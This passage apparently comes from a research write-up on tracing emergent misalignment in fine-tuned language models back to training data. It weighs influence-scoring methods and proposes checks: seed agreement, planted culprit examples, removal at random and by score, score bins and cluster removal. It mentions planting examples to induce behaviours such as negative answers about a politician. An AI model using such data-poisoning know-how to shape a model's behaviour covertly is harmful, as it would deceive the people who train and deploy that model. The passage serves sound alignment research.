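An uneven ranking can come from errors that are much larger for some examples than for others. In the test with leaked mathematics problems, LoGRA gave a leaked problem's own copy in the training data a score of about 4,600, while the highest score of any example averaged about 390,000. For problems that had no copy in the training data, the highest score averaged even more, about 1.9 million.

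Examples can also have correct high scores without explaining most of the behaviour, because a minor but unique example can outrank important redundant ones. Tailor and colleagues point out that ranking examples separately over-counts near-duplicates, so the top of a list may contain many versions of one example.

Even when examples really do differ in influence, the low-scoring ones can still be harmful, as the career advice showed. *Concept Influence* describes its results as showing that a small fraction of the data can dominate misalignment. But training on only the top-scoring examples shows that they are enough to cause misalignment, not that the model would stay aligned without them.

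### Checks to run before drawing a conclusion

An investigator can test each premise, starting with the checks that need the fewest training runs. The first is to measure how often the behaviour occurs in the original model, and in a copy fine-tuned on harmless examples of the same form. If the rate is high in either model, the examples under investigation may not be the cause.

| Check | Result that favours a diffuse cause | Result that favours another explanation |
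|---|---|---|
| Compare scores across seeds | None on its own | Low agreement: noisy scores, or examples that hardly differ |
| Plant a known culprit | Method finds it, but the real ranking is flat | Method misses it: the flat ranking means little |
| Remove top-scoring examples, and as many at random | Both lower the rate slightly and equally | Top-scoring removal lowers it much more: a concentrated cause |
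| Train on each score bin separately | All bins produce the behaviour | Only one bin produces it: a few culprits |
| Train on one narrow topic at a time | Every topic produces the behaviour | Only one topic produces it: a cause within that topic |
| Remove whole clusters of similar examples | No cluster has a large effect | One cluster has a large effect: culprits that hid one another |

High agreement between rankings from different seeds, as in the career-advice experiments, shows that the differences between scores are not mainly random. It doesn't show that the scores measure influence, because a method that always scores short texts higher would also give similar rankings for every seed. Low agreement could mean that the scores are too noisy to detect real differences, or that all the examples have equal effects, in which case only noise would determine their order.

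To test an influence method, planted examples have to cause a behaviour that the investigator can measure, and retraining without them should make that behaviour disappear. This is difficult for emergent misalignment, since a few bad examples in a large benign dataset often have no visible effect. Planting a more direct behaviour, such as negative answers about one politician, is easier. But finding the examples that cause it doesn't prove that the method can trace misalignment to career advice, where the training examples and the test questions have little in common.

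The test also needs a control for simple text matching. Dagli and colleagues found that AirRep, a method that compares texts using a trained encoder, put the leaked copy of a problem in its top ten 92% of the time. It did slightly better on leaked problems that the model had not memorised than on those it had, so it was detecting duplicates rather than causes. Planting examples that resemble the query but have no effect on the model would reveal when a method is only matching text.

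The effect of removing examples by score is informative only when compared with the effect of removing the same number at random. *Concept Influence* includes an experiment on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations of which 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations raised a harmfulness score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave a score of 0.8, with no loss of conversational ability. Some of that difference may come from training on a twentieth of the data, and fine-tuning on a random 5% would show how much.

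If removing the top-scoring examples reduces the behaviour no more than removing random ones, the scores may be useless or the cause may be diffuse, and the planted culprit is needed to tell which. If neither removal has any effect, the examples may be redundant, the dataset may be well above a threshold, or the behaviour may not come from the data at all.

Retraining on separate score bins helps to distinguish the possible causes of a flat ranking. Suppose training on the full dataset adds 40 points to the misalignment rate. The investigator divides the dataset into ten bins by influence score and retrains on each one, keeping the number of training steps constant. If each bin adds about 4 points, the examples probably make small contributions that add up. If each adds about 40, the bins are largely interchangeable. If none adds anything, the behaviour needs more examples than a bin contains,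 or a combination of examples that the bins have split up. If one bin adds all 40 points and the others add none, a small group of examples is probably responsible, even if the ranking looked flat.

Bins can still give misleading results if the scores are wrong. If twenty redundant examples that cause the behaviour have scores near zero, they could be spread across all ten bins, and each bin would produce the behaviour because it contained one or two of them. Training on one narrow topic at a time avoids this problem because the data is divided by content rather than by score. If every topic produces the behaviour on its own, no single topic is necessary, though the model may have had the tendency before training. Comparing these results with those from training on harmless examples on the same topics would help to test that possibility.

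Removing whole clusters is the best test when the examples that cause the misalignment resemble one another, because it removes all the substitutes at once. If removing a cluster has a large effect even though its members each score close to zero, that is strong evidence of redundancy or a threshold. If no cluster has a large effect, the cause may be diffuse, but two clusters could also be substitutes for each other. Testing for that requires removing clusters in pairs or training on random combinations of them, as in the block design described earlier.

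These checks require very different numbers of fine-tuning runs. With twelve runs per condition, as in the career-advice experiments, removing the top fifth, the bottom fifth and a random fifth separately takes 36 runs. Testing ten score bins takes 120, and removing each of 20 clusters in turn takes 240. Removing every pair of those clusters would take another 2,280, so it makes sense to test only pairs whose clusters seem likely to substitute for each other.
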